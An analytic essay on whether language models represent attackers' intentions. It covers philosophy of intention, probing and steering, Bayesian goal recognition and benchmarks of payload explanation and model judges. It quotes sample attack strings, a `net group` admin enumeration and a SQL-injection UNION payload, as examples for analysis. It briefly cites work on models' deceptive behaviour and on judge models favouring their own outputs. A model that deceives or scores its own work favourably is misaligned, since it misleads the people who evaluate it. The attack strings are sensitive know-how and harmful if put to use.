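# Do language models represent the intentions behind security events?

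## What it means to represent an intention

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Security teams use them to explain suspicious commands, sort alerts and name types of attack. These tasks involve *security events*, which are recorded actions that may matter to security, such as commands, logins, web requests or file changes. The person or program that caused an event is the *actor*, and defenders usually want to know what the actor was trying to achieve. A language model can give a fluent answer, but it is hard to tell whether that answer depends on something inside the model that represents the actor's intention, or only on the similarity between the event's text and the model's training data.

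On a Windows network, the command `net group "domain admins" /domain` lists the accounts that hold administrator rights over the whole network. An auditor under contract might run it to check for people who should no longer have those rights, while an intruder with a stolen password might run it to find out whose account to steal next. The two log entries may be identical except for the account name and the time.

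Both uses are ordinary. MITRE ATT&CK's *Permission Groups Discovery* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists this line among those used by the hacking groups FIN7, OilRig and Turla. The same line appears in *T1069.002*, a page of ready-made tests that defenders can run on their own machines. According to MITRE ATT&CK, preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because it abuses a feature of the system. Administrators need that feature to check who has administrator rights.

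### Function, goal, motive, authorisation and harm

The *function* of a command is what it does when it runs. Here it prints a list, whether the auditor or the intruder sends it. A *goal* is what the actor is trying to bring about, and a *motive* is the actor's reason for having that goal. The motive can vary while the function stays the same. For example, MITRE ATT&CK records that FIN7, a cybercrime group, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, have both used `net group` to look up the groups on a victim's network.

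*Authorisation* and *harmfulness* are also distinct from intention, although both often correlate with what the actor is trying to do. Authorisation is whether the system's owner has allowed the actor to do this, and harmfulness concerns the action's effects. Four invented actors, all typing the same line, show how these properties can vary separately.

| Actor | Goal | Motive | Authorised to run the command? | Harmful if the plan succeeds? |
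|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | An accurate record of who holds administrator rights | A paid contract | Yes | No |
| Intruder | Control of an administrator's account | Money or espionage | No | Yes |
| Departing employee | A private copy of the customer records | A better offer from a competitor | Yes | Yes |
| Uninvited researcher | A repaired weakness | Reputation, or public spirit | No | No |

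The departing employee is the difficult case for a defender. Her account is valid, her job includes reviewing administrator groups, she runs the command from her own desk at ten in the morning, and every permission check passes. But she wants to know which colleagues could notice what she is about to copy. A model that answers "authorised user, routine activity" is right about her authorisation but wrong about her intention. Harm can also occur without intent, for example if the auditor accidentally crashes a server.

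Security work has its own vocabulary for purposes, which falls somewhere between function and goal. The ATT&CK catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE maintains, sorts attacker behaviour into *tactics*, the attacker's immediate objectives, and *techniques*, the methods for reaching them. It files the `net group` command under the technique Domain Groups and the tactic Discovery, which means learning about the victim's network. *On the Uses of Large Language Models to Interpret Ambiguous Cyberattack Descriptions* (Fayyazi and Yang, 2023) describes the catalogue as an account of how and why attackers act, and treats tactics as adversarial intents. But a tactic gives at best the immediate reason for one step of an attack, so a model that names the right tactic has classified that step without necessarily identifying what the attacker ultimately wanted. Discovery, for example, fits FIN7 and Volt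 Typhoon equally well and leaves out what either group wanted. The immediate reason can also be ambiguous. In side-loading, an attacker plants a malicious code library and then starts a legitimate program that loads it. The catalogue gave this technique three tactics (privilege escalation, defence evasion and persistence), and Fayyazi and Yang note that a reader might well choose a fourth, execution. In their May 2023 copy of the catalogue, only 3 of the 97 descriptions labelled with privilege escalation had no other tactic.

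### What an intention is, and whose it is

A person can have a goal without intending to pursue it. Someone may want a company's customer database for months and do nothing about it. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the object of an intention is something one might do, whereas a goal is a state of affairs. *Intention* therefore means here the actor's commitment to a goal and to a plan for reaching it. Because the plan may be partial, an intruder who lists the administrators may not have decided which of them to attack. A model could therefore represent the intention correctly and still fail to predict the next command.

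The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe approached intention through the question "Why?". An intruder might type a command to list the administrators, list them to choose an account to steal, and steal the account to reach the database. These answers run from means to end, while the intruder's own reasoning ran from end to means, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. A model's explanation can stop at any point in this series. For example, "This command enumerates privileged accounts" correctly states the command's function but not why the intruder wants the list. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* also distinguishes intending to act, acting intentionally, and intending something further *in* acting. Defenders mostly care about the further intention, since there is rarely any doubt that the intruder typed the command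 on purpose.

The person talking to the model, here called the *requester*, may not be the actor. When an analyst pastes an intruder's command into a chat window and asks what it is for, the analyst is the requester and the intruder is the actor. When somebody asks a model how to list a network's administrators, the requester may be about to become an actor, and the model has only the request as evidence. A refusal in the second case is evidence about how the model responds to risky-looking requests, but poor evidence about whether it can work out from a log what an intruder was doing.

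Whether a model represents someone else's intention is a separate question from whether it has aims of its own, though the two are easily confused. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) tests *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, to find out whether a model's deceptive behaviour reflects an intention of its own. An example from Anscombe, which Thompson retells, shows the difference. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. A model that represents an intruder's intention is in the detective's position, and can do so without intending to break in itself.

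### Three requirements

Machine-learning researchers call any intermediate state of a neural network a "representation", as Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In that sense, a model represents the intruder as soon as it processes the log. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. Harding requires that the internal state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the state could in principle be wrong. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) requires information that the system can exploit, that makes its behaviour robust, and that helps cause that behaviour. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for representing beliefs, each a matter of degree.

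Together, these proposals give three requirements for representing an intention. Information about the intention must be *present* in the model's hidden states, the model must *use* that information to produce its answer, and both conditions must *hold across changes* in wording and setting.

A token is a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes the list through a long series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Herrmann and Levinstein stress that the model predicts the next token from a single hidden state, the one for the last token at the last layer. The account name at the start of a log entry can therefore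 affect the answer only if information about it reaches that hidden state.

Presence has a mathematical definition. Write *Z* for the actor's goal and *R* for the hidden state. The mutual information between them, the measure that Yetman adopts, is

*I*(*R*, *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *R*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the average uncertainty about the goal and *H*(*Z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Presence requires a value above zero. Suppose that audits and thefts each account for half of the times the `net group` line occurs, so that the uncertainty is one bit. If the model receives the bare command and nothing else, its hidden states are identical in both cases, the remaining uncertainty is still one bit, and the mutual information is zero. No improvement in the model can change that. If the log also shows a maintenance ticket for every audit and for no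 theft, the mutual information can rise to the full bit.

It is also a weak requirement that the information be present in the hidden states. If different inputs produce different hidden states, anything one can extract from the prompt can also be extracted from the hidden states. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) lists this among the known limitations of this kind of analysis. It is more useful to ask whether the information has a form that a simple reader can pick up.

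That reader is the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They collect hidden states for many log entries already known to be "audit" or "theft", have the probe classify each entry from its hidden states alone, and adjust the probe after each error. They keep it small because a powerful probe might work out the answer itself, whereas the model's later layers could also learn anything a small probe can. As Yetman notes, a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. Even a successful probe may have detected something else that goes with the property. For example, if every audit in the training data has a ticket number and no theft does, a probe that detects ticket numbers will score perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein found this problem in probes for true and false statements, whose accuracy on common facts fell from over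 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. In Yetman's example, a street map carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information to navigate. Similarly, a model might hold information about the actor's goal but base its answer on the name of the command. To test whether the model uses the information about the goal, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

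*Steering* is the simplest way to do this. Researchers add a chosen vector (another list of numbers) to the model's hidden states, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Here *v* is the vector and *α* sets its strength. To find *v*, they show the model inputs related to a concept, collect the hidden states and calculate a direction from them, a procedure that *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls input reading. For the running example, *v* could be the average hidden state over thefts minus the average over audits. Yetman describes a clear example from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues took a model trained only on lists of moves, added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and found that the model then predicted moves that suited the altered board.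 For intention, a comparable result would be that shifting the hidden state from "audit" to "theft" also changed the model's forecast of the next step and its advice on what to check. If the model only used the word "malicious" more often, the vector might merely have changed its word choice. Null results are also hard to interpret, since a second route through the network may produce the same answer.

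The third requirement is that the model's behaviour stays the same when only the surface form of an event changes. MITRE ATT&CK lists attackers who shorten `/domain` to `/dom` and others who get the same information from separate tools such as AdFind; on Linux, they can use `ldapsearch`. A model that represents the actor's purpose should treat these alike when the circumstances are alike, and should treat two identical `net group` lines differently when the circumstances differ. There is no fixed range of cases over which this must hold. Yetman argues that robustness is always relative to a task and an environment, so anyone who claims that a model represents intentions should say where this has been checked, such as on Windows logs or web requests.

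### Why a correct label is not enough

In 2021 Velazco published a detection rule for Splunk, a security-monitoring product. The rule matches the program name (`net.exe` or `net1.exe`) and fragments of the command, such as `group`, `/do` and `Domain Admins`. Its ATT&CK labels, Domain Groups and Discovery, are correct whenever the intruder's command triggers it, but it would attach the same labels to the auditor's command. The rule has no hidden states, and nothing in it varies with anyone's purpose.

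A language model that gives the same label might work in much the same way, or it might equally have used the whole log and a representation of the actor's plan. The label alone therefore doesn't show that the model has such a representation, that it uses it, or that the representation is stable across settings. Yetman makes the general argument with the example of Maha, a driver whose partner calls to ask her to collect the children from school by an unfamiliar route. She arrives with the children. She may have had a map, in her head or on her phone, or she may have tried every road, or taken every right turn and happened to get there. Failure wouldn't show that she had no map, because the map might have been slightly wrong or the road closed. Similarly, a model that mistakes the auditor for an intruder may have represented an intention incorrectly.

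High scores over many varied cases are better evidence than one label. They show that something correlated with the right answer influenced the output, but not what it was. It could be a *surface pattern*, a feature of the text that tends to occur with a label without making it correct, and security data are full of these. For this reason, Aoshima and Akiyama require that a theory-of-mind task be impossible to solve by associative learning alone.

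Pattern matching and understanding can, however, coexist in one model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a hierarchy of mechanisms. At the bottom are memorised passages and word statistics. Above them are concepts that unite many descriptions of one thing, then connected facts about the current state of the world, and at the top compact principles that replace a store of separate facts. The higher mechanisms do not displace the lower ones, and a single model can contain all of them. The distinction is also unclear at the lower levels. Some critics liken language models to tables that retrieve the nearest stored match, and Yetman replies that a table that groups new inputs by shared features is already using representations of those features.

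For the `net group` line, the bottom of the range would be a memorized association between the string and the word "Discovery". A somewhat higher level would be a concept of reconnaissance that also covers `ldapsearch` and a description in French. At a higher level still, the model would track this particular actor, who logged in with a stolen password an hour ago and does not yet have an administrator's account. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which of these mechanisms a given model uses on a given task, and the answer can differ between two questions about the same log.

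## How an intention can be inferred from events

An observer who knows how auditors and intruders usually behave can infer from an action the goal that best explains it. Computer scientists call this *plan recognition* or *goal recognition*, and psychologists call it *inverse planning* because it reverses planning, which goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Research on this problem began decades before language models existed, and it specifies what a correct answer about an actor's goal should depend on.

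### The formula

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat the problem as an application of Bayes' rule. Their version also conditions every term on the actor's surroundings. Without that, it reads

*P*(goal | events) ∝ *P*(events | goal) × *P*(goal).

The term on the left, the *posterior*, is the probability that the actor has a certain goal, given the recorded events. *P*(events | goal), the *likelihood*, is how probable those events would be if the actor had that goal. *P*(goal), the *prior*, is how probable the goal was before anyone looked at the events. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to one.

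Because of that scaling, a goal missing from the list gets zero probability. If a defender considers only audits and break-ins, a departing employee who is copying customer records will be classified as an auditor or an intruder, most likely an auditor.

With two candidates, it is easier to work in odds. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one candidate than under the other.

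### The administrator list, with numbers

Suppose that one in 1,000 login sessions on a company's network belongs to an intruder and the rest belong to people doing ordinary work (all numbers in this example are invented). An analyst sees a session that uses the `net group` command to list the administrators, which is 20 times more likely in an intruder's session. The session also comes from an unusual workstation at an unusual hour, a combination 30 times more likely for an intruder. The analyst then finds a matching audit ticket, which is 50 times more likely if the work is legitimate.

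| Evidence added | Effect on the odds | Odds of an intruder | Probability of an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The command | × 20 | 20 to 999 | about 2% |
| Unusual workstation and hour | × 30 | 600 to 999 | about 38% |
| Matching audit ticket | ÷ 50 | 12 to 999 | about 1.2% |

The command is fairly strong evidence, but about 98% of the sessions that contain it are innocent because innocent sessions are so common.

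Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent once we know the kind of actor. Among legitimate users, for example, having a ticket must not make an odd hour more likely. Real evidence often violates this assumption. If the company's auditors always work at night from a spare machine, the ticket explains the odd hour, the factor of 30 no longer applies, and the true probability is well below 1.2%. The example gives the workstation and the hour one joint factor because they, too, may not be independent.

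### Where the likelihoods come from

The hard part is finding the likelihoods. Baker and colleagues derive them by assuming that actors are rational, meaning that they tend to take efficient routes to their goals, with some noise. They tested this on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked destinations and rated how likely each destination was. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to destination B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated B as less likely. The formula gives the same result, since an actor heading for B would probably have used the gap.

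The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A crude rule that used only the last move, picking whatever the dot had just moved towards, reached 0.96. These figures measure agreement with human judgement, not accuracy. The model and the rule differed clearly only on a small set of trials in which the latest moves suited two destinations equally well and the earlier path favoured one of them. People took the earlier path into account, but the rule could not. A good average score can therefore come from a single cue, and specially chosen cases are needed to detect this. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises a similar concern that deep-learning systems may solve such tasks by shortcuts.

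A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to get likelihoods from ordinary planning software. For each candidate goal, the software computes the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

*P*(events | goal) / *P*(not those events | goal) = *e*^(−*β*Δ),

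where *β* sets how strongly the actor prefers cheap plans. An action therefore supports a goal to the extent that avoiding the action would make the goal harder to reach. An intruder who wants an administrator's account would have to guess at names without the list, while someone installing a printer loses nothing by skipping it. The command is therefore evidence for the intruder over the printer installer. It does little to separate the intruder from the auditor, who needs the list just as much.

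Ramírez and Geffner tried the method on six kinds of problem, including computer intrusion. In the intrusion problems, a simulated hacker pursued one of about 15 goals, each a combination of attacks on particular servers. With only 10% of the hacker's actions visible, the program always gave the true goal the top rank, although an average of 1.8 goals tied for it. With half the actions visible, the program picked out the true goal every time. However, the hacker always followed a shortest plan. Every goal on the list was also an attack, so the test did not measure whether the program could tell an attacker from an auditor.

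Real logs also have gaps. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) describes a program that can infer the plans of intruders who hide some of their actions. The program has a library of recipes for attacks. The recipe for stealing data, for example, is to scan the system, break in, gain full control, export the data and delete the logs. If the record shows someone gaining full control with no earlier break-in, the program infers an unseen scan and break-in, because the recipe requires both. If the logs have disappeared, it infers that someone deleted them. The program then gives a probability for each combination of goal and plan. If an intention is a commitment to both, this comes closer to describing an intention than a probability for the goal alone.

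Goals can also concern other people. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to infer whether one agent is helping or hindering another. The auditor and the intruder differ in much the same way, since the auditor is working for the network's owner and the intruder is working against them.

### What follows for a reader of intentions

The formula makes predictions about any reader, human or machine, whose answers depend on the actor's goal. An experimenter can test each prediction by changing one fact and keeping the others the same.

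Such a reader should respond to context and to base rates. In the example, the ticket lowers the probability of an intruder from 38% to 1.2% for the same command. If the defenders have already confirmed a break-in and think that one session in ten is the intruder's, the same three pieces of evidence give odds of 12 to 9, or a probability of about 57%. A model that gives the same answer for both networks is not taking the base rate into account.

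It should also predict what the actor will do next. Baker and colleagues derive the forecast by averaging over goals:

*P*(next event | events) = Σ *P*(next event | goal) × *P*(goal | events).

Suppose 40% of intruders go on to try an administrator's password and legitimate users almost never do. The forecast for that step is then 15% before the analyst finds the ticket and about 0.5% afterwards. If a model changes its label from "malicious" to "benign" when given the ticket but still predicts the password attempt, its label and its forecast do not come from the same estimate of the goal.

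Rewording a command should not change the inferred intention unless the wording is itself evidence. If auditors and intruders abbreviate `/domain` to `/dom` equally often, the likelihood ratio is the same for either spelling. But if intruders abbreviate more often to evade detection rules, a good reader should take the spelling into account, in proportion to its strength as evidence. A test of rewording therefore needs variants that are equally natural for both kinds of actor.

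Finally, evidence should count for less when the actor could have planted it. The ticket in the example divides the odds by 50, which would be right if, say, half of comparable legitimate sessions had a matching ticket and only 1% of intruders' sessions did. If intruders can write to the ticket system and a quarter of them file a false ticket, the ticket only halves the odds, which leaves the probability of an intruder at about 23%. Geib and Goldman's program treats every report it receives as true, and they say this assumption must be questioned when the actor is hostile. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) models an agent whose reward depends partly on what an observer believes about its goal. An observer facing such an agent has to estimate how likely someone who wants to look like an auditor would be to produce the same evidence.

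### When the events leave the question open

If the events are equally likely under two goals, the likelihood ratio is one and the observer's prior odds don't change. Geib and Goldman work through such a case, in which the record shows a break-in and then missing logs. Their program allows for up to three unobserved actions. Of the nine sequences of actions that fit, the same number end in theft as in vandalism. With nothing else to favour either goal, the program correctly rates them as equally likely. A model that confidently names theft has made a mistake, even if the intruder did turn out to be a thief. An altered web page in the record would be evidence of vandalism.

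Motives are even harder to infer, since a criminal group and an espionage group may take the same steps until they control an administrator's account. Their use of the account may be more informative about their motives.

Sometimes an intruder's plan is still incomplete, so there is no fact yet about what they ultimately intend. The intruder may also change the plan later. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people a dot's whole path and asked which destination it had "had in mind" at an earlier point. Models that assumed a single fixed goal correlated with people's answers at under 0.6, compared with 0.95 for the model that allowed goals to change. An incident report that infers from the final theft that the intruder intended it from the first command also assumes a fixed goal, which may be wrong.

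An intention is also hard to infer when the actor is mistaken. If someone breaks into a decoy server believing that it holds customer records, the server's real contents do not reveal their goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that differences between an agent's model of the world and its actual environment strictly limit what anyone can learn about its goals from its behaviour.

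### Language models as goal recognisers

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests four language models on the classical task. Each prompt contained the rules of a small artificial world, its starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions an agent had taken. The model had to give every goal a probability and return the goal or goals it rated highest. The worlds involved stacking blocks, moving about a campus, delivering packages and working in a dockyard. None had security content, so the test measured goal recognition in general. The paper compares the models with a conventional program that works out which actions every plan for a goal must include and counts how many have occurred.

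*Accuracy* is the share of problems in which the returned goals included the true one. *Precision* gives less credit to answers that list more goals, so a correct answer that lists four goals scores a quarter.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, all actions seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
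| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, behaved as the formula predicts. It listed an average of 4.9 goals when it had seen little of the evidence and 1.3 when it had seen all of it, by which point it was almost always right. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, gained about as much accuracy from the extra evidence but had lower overall accuracy than GPT-OSS at every stage. Qwen often returned nothing or broke the required format, so its scores are a poor measure of how well it infers goals.

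Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of these worlds and failed to integrate the evidence, since its accuracy hardly changed. This seems slightly too harsh, because GPT-4o cut its answers from 4.1 goals to 1.8 without losing accuracy, which it could not have done by dropping goals at random. Its perfect accuracy in the campus world is less impressive than it looks, because there were only two candidate goals and GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 of them when 10% of the actions were visible.

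Another weakness of the comparison between models is that the gap may reflect both how well each model can infer goals and how much it reasoned. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation so that the explanation could not influence the scores. But when GPT-OSS saw all the actions, it produced about 7,800 tokens per problem, against roughly 900 for GPT-4o and 1,100 for GPT-5.4, so it had probably worked through the problem before it wrote down any score. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4o would improve if it reasoned first.

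The models' explanations were unreliable. GPT-4o justified one answer by claiming that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. The models also had trouble when actions were missing from a sequence, partly because the prompt didn't warn them that this could happen. GPT-5.4 sometimes allowed for a missing action, much as Geib and Goldman's program does, but GPT-OSS once rated all the goals equally, and Qwen called one sequence impossible.

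All of these problems used familiar names. Gusmão and colleagues did not test whether GPT-OSS would do as well with disguised names, so the prediction about rewording remains untested here. The nearest evidence is about making plans rather than recognising them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks with ordinary names and none with obfuscated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the disguised worlds, but in the four it did not recognise, its score fell by only 4, 1, 1 and 1 tasks. Dependence on familiar wording varies a great deal between models, and a result from an older model may not hold for newer ones.

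### Combining evidence with base rates

Other researchers have tested directly whether models revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) covered five families of models trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the rule. But Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally violate it. The results are compatible, since a model can follow the rule more closely than smaller models do and still violate it. How the question is asked may also matter, as the two models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason.

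The most relevant error for security is giving the prior too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's updating as

final log-odds = *w* × prior log-odds + effect of the evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1. On arithmetic questions, nine models had a *w* between 0.20 and 0.65, and it was lower when the new information came from a tool than when a user stated it. If a model treated the `net group` command the same way, the prior odds of 1 to 999 would become something between 1 to 89 and 1 to 4. The model would then put the probability of an intruder between 18% and 83% based on the command alone, when the correct figure is 2%. Nobody has shown that the weights measured on arithmetic questions apply to logs, but a much smaller error of this kind would still produce many false alarms.

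*AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports a similar failure. A model with a strong prior belief was given 25 statements for it and 25 against. Balanced evidence should leave a belief roughly unchanged, but the model's fell to 0.51, while an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. The order of the evidence can also affect a model's belief, though under Bayes' rule it should not. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models matched Bayesian predictions moderately well, but their probability of convicting dropped sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence. Intrusion logs often follow the same order, with one telling event and then hours of routine activity.

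Some systems avoid these errors by doing the arithmetic outside the language model. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the model supplies only the likelihood of each action given a goal, and a separate procedure combines the likelihoods. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal and then compare the predictions with what the person did. This may well be the better way to build a tool, but a correct answer from such a system depends partly on the procedure around the model, so it does not show that the model would have reached the same answer from the raw events.

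## Explaining a single attack payload

The payload of a web attack is often a short string in a form field or a web address. Suppose someone types `' UNION SELECT username, password FROM users --` into the search box of an online shop. If the shop pastes the text into a database query without checking it, the quotation mark ends the search term, the database treats the rest as a command, and the results page lists account names and passwords. Anyone who knows databases can tell from the text what the payload does, and probably also the sender's immediate goal, which is to see the account table. But they can't tell from the text whether the sender is a thief or a tester the shop hired.

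*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PayloadSemBench, a benchmark of 240 attack payloads for measuring how well language models explain them.

### The payloads and the four tasks

The benchmark covers five types of attack. SQL injection, as in the example, inserts commands into a database query. Cross-site scripting plants a script that runs in another visitor's browser, and command injection makes the server run system commands. Path traversal reaches files outside the folder meant to be public, and server-side request forgery makes the server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

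Sun and colleagues took 100 attack payloads from two public collections, used two language models to write a disguised variant of each, and wrote 40 benign requests by hand. They tested all of these on deliberately vulnerable practice applications. Of the 200 attack payloads, 174 worked or at least showed their mechanism, 9 failed, and they could not determine the effect of the other 17. No attacker sent these strings to a victim as part of the benchmark, so there is no actor whose motive a model could get right or wrong.

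A model saw little more than the payload itself and had to give four things in one structured answer:

- the type of attack, or "benign" (a classification by function);
- the "attack intent", meaning the primary goal, the prerequisites and the key parts of the payload;
- whether someone had disguised the payload, and by what technique;
- the severity, from 1 for a harmless probe to 5 for full control of the system or the like (a measure of potential harm).

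Three security specialists produced the reference labels, and a fourth checked 200 of them. In the first round, the three worked independently and agreed poorly on intent. Their weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was between 0.22 and 0.41 for intent, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for severity. A stricter scoring guide raised agreement on intent to between 0.53 and 0.65, and the three settled their remaining differences by discussion. The fourth specialist's marks agreed closely with the final labels. Even so, it was not obvious to the specialists what counts as a good account of a payload's intent until they had settled on a scoring guide.

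### What the intent score measures

Another language model, the judge, gives each explanation three marks out of 5. Accuracy, which counts for half the total, is whether the explanation gets the payload's target and mechanism right. Completeness of reasoning counts for 0.3 and covers the main parts of the payload and the steps by which it works. Sensitivity to context counts for 0.2 and covers where the payload enters the application and what conditions it needs. An explanation with marks of 5, 4 and 3 therefore scores

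0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.3.

For the search-box payload, a full-mark answer would name the account table, explain the quotation mark and the `UNION`, and add that the attack needs an unchecked input and the right number of columns. It would not mention who typed the line or why. A thief and a hired tester could copy the line from the same public collection, and the same answer would earn full marks for both. As with the bare `net group` command, no model could determine the person or the motive from the text alone. The score therefore measures how well a model explains the payload's function and immediate goal, and a high score is not evidence for or against its ability to work out a motive.

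The scoring guide also makes high scores fairly easy to get, because an explanation with the right type but an incomplete mechanism scores about 3, and the models rarely got the type wrong.

| Model | Type accuracy | Intent, DeepSeek as judge | Intent, GPT-5.6 Luna as judge | Exact severity matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.948 | 4.66 | 3.96 | 0.358 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.948 | 4.57 | 4.01 | 0.354 |
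| Kimi K3 | 0.931 | 4.65 | 4.13 | 0.542 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.944 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 0.546 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models are strong on type and intent and weak on severity. The models did overrate severity much more often than they underrated it. But the size of the gap between intent and severity depends heavily on the choice of measure, since an explanation can get partial credit while a severity rating that is one level off gets none. The average severity error was only 0.60 to 0.88 levels. When that error is converted to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the largest possible error of four levels, the gap shrinks from 0.39–0.57 to 0.08–0.15.

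### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, Sun and colleagues had two experts mark 192 of the explanations. The judge's totals differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.25 points, and 94.3% were within one point. However, the experts' mean was 4.806, so even giving every explanation a 5 would have produced a smaller mean difference, 0.194 points.

The judge did worse at telling better explanations from poorer ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two raters give identical scores, was 0.490. Spearman's correlation, which compares only how two raters rank the items, was 0.320. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.94 between model judges and experts across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69.

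The correlation is probably weak partly because almost all the scores were high, which leaves little to rank. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gives the same reason for a weak correlation it reports. But the two experts scored within the same narrow range and still agreed with an ICC of 0.756, so the explanations differed in ways that the experts could agree on and the judge mostly missed.

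The judge was also DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the four models under test. Evidence on whether judges favour their own work is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the preference disappeared in blind evaluation when the material had no trace of a model's writing style. Payload explanations are ordinary prose, which can carry such traces, so the first result seems more relevant.

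As a safeguard, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from another company, mark everything again. Luna also put Qwen first, but moved DeepSeek from second place to last. It marked DeepSeek 0.70 points lower than DeepSeek had marked itself, and the other three models 0.50 to 0.56 points lower. The extra 0.17 is about as large as the whole difference between the best and worst models in DeepSeek's marking. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but Luna may have preferences too, and *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that separating self-preference from real quality requires human scores.

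The human experts gave higher marks than either judge on the sample they marked, so Luna's lower marks do not show that the explanations were poor. The judges' agreement about Qwen is weak evidence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people, especially on subjective criteria.

The information a judge is given may matter more than which model it is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on finding errors in text, with and without the source that the text had to follow. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source, barely better than chance (0.5), and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The PayloadSemBench judge was given the payload, which is most of what it needed, but not an expert's answer or the application that the payload targeted. It agreed least with the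 experts on sensitivity to context (a kappa of 0.183).

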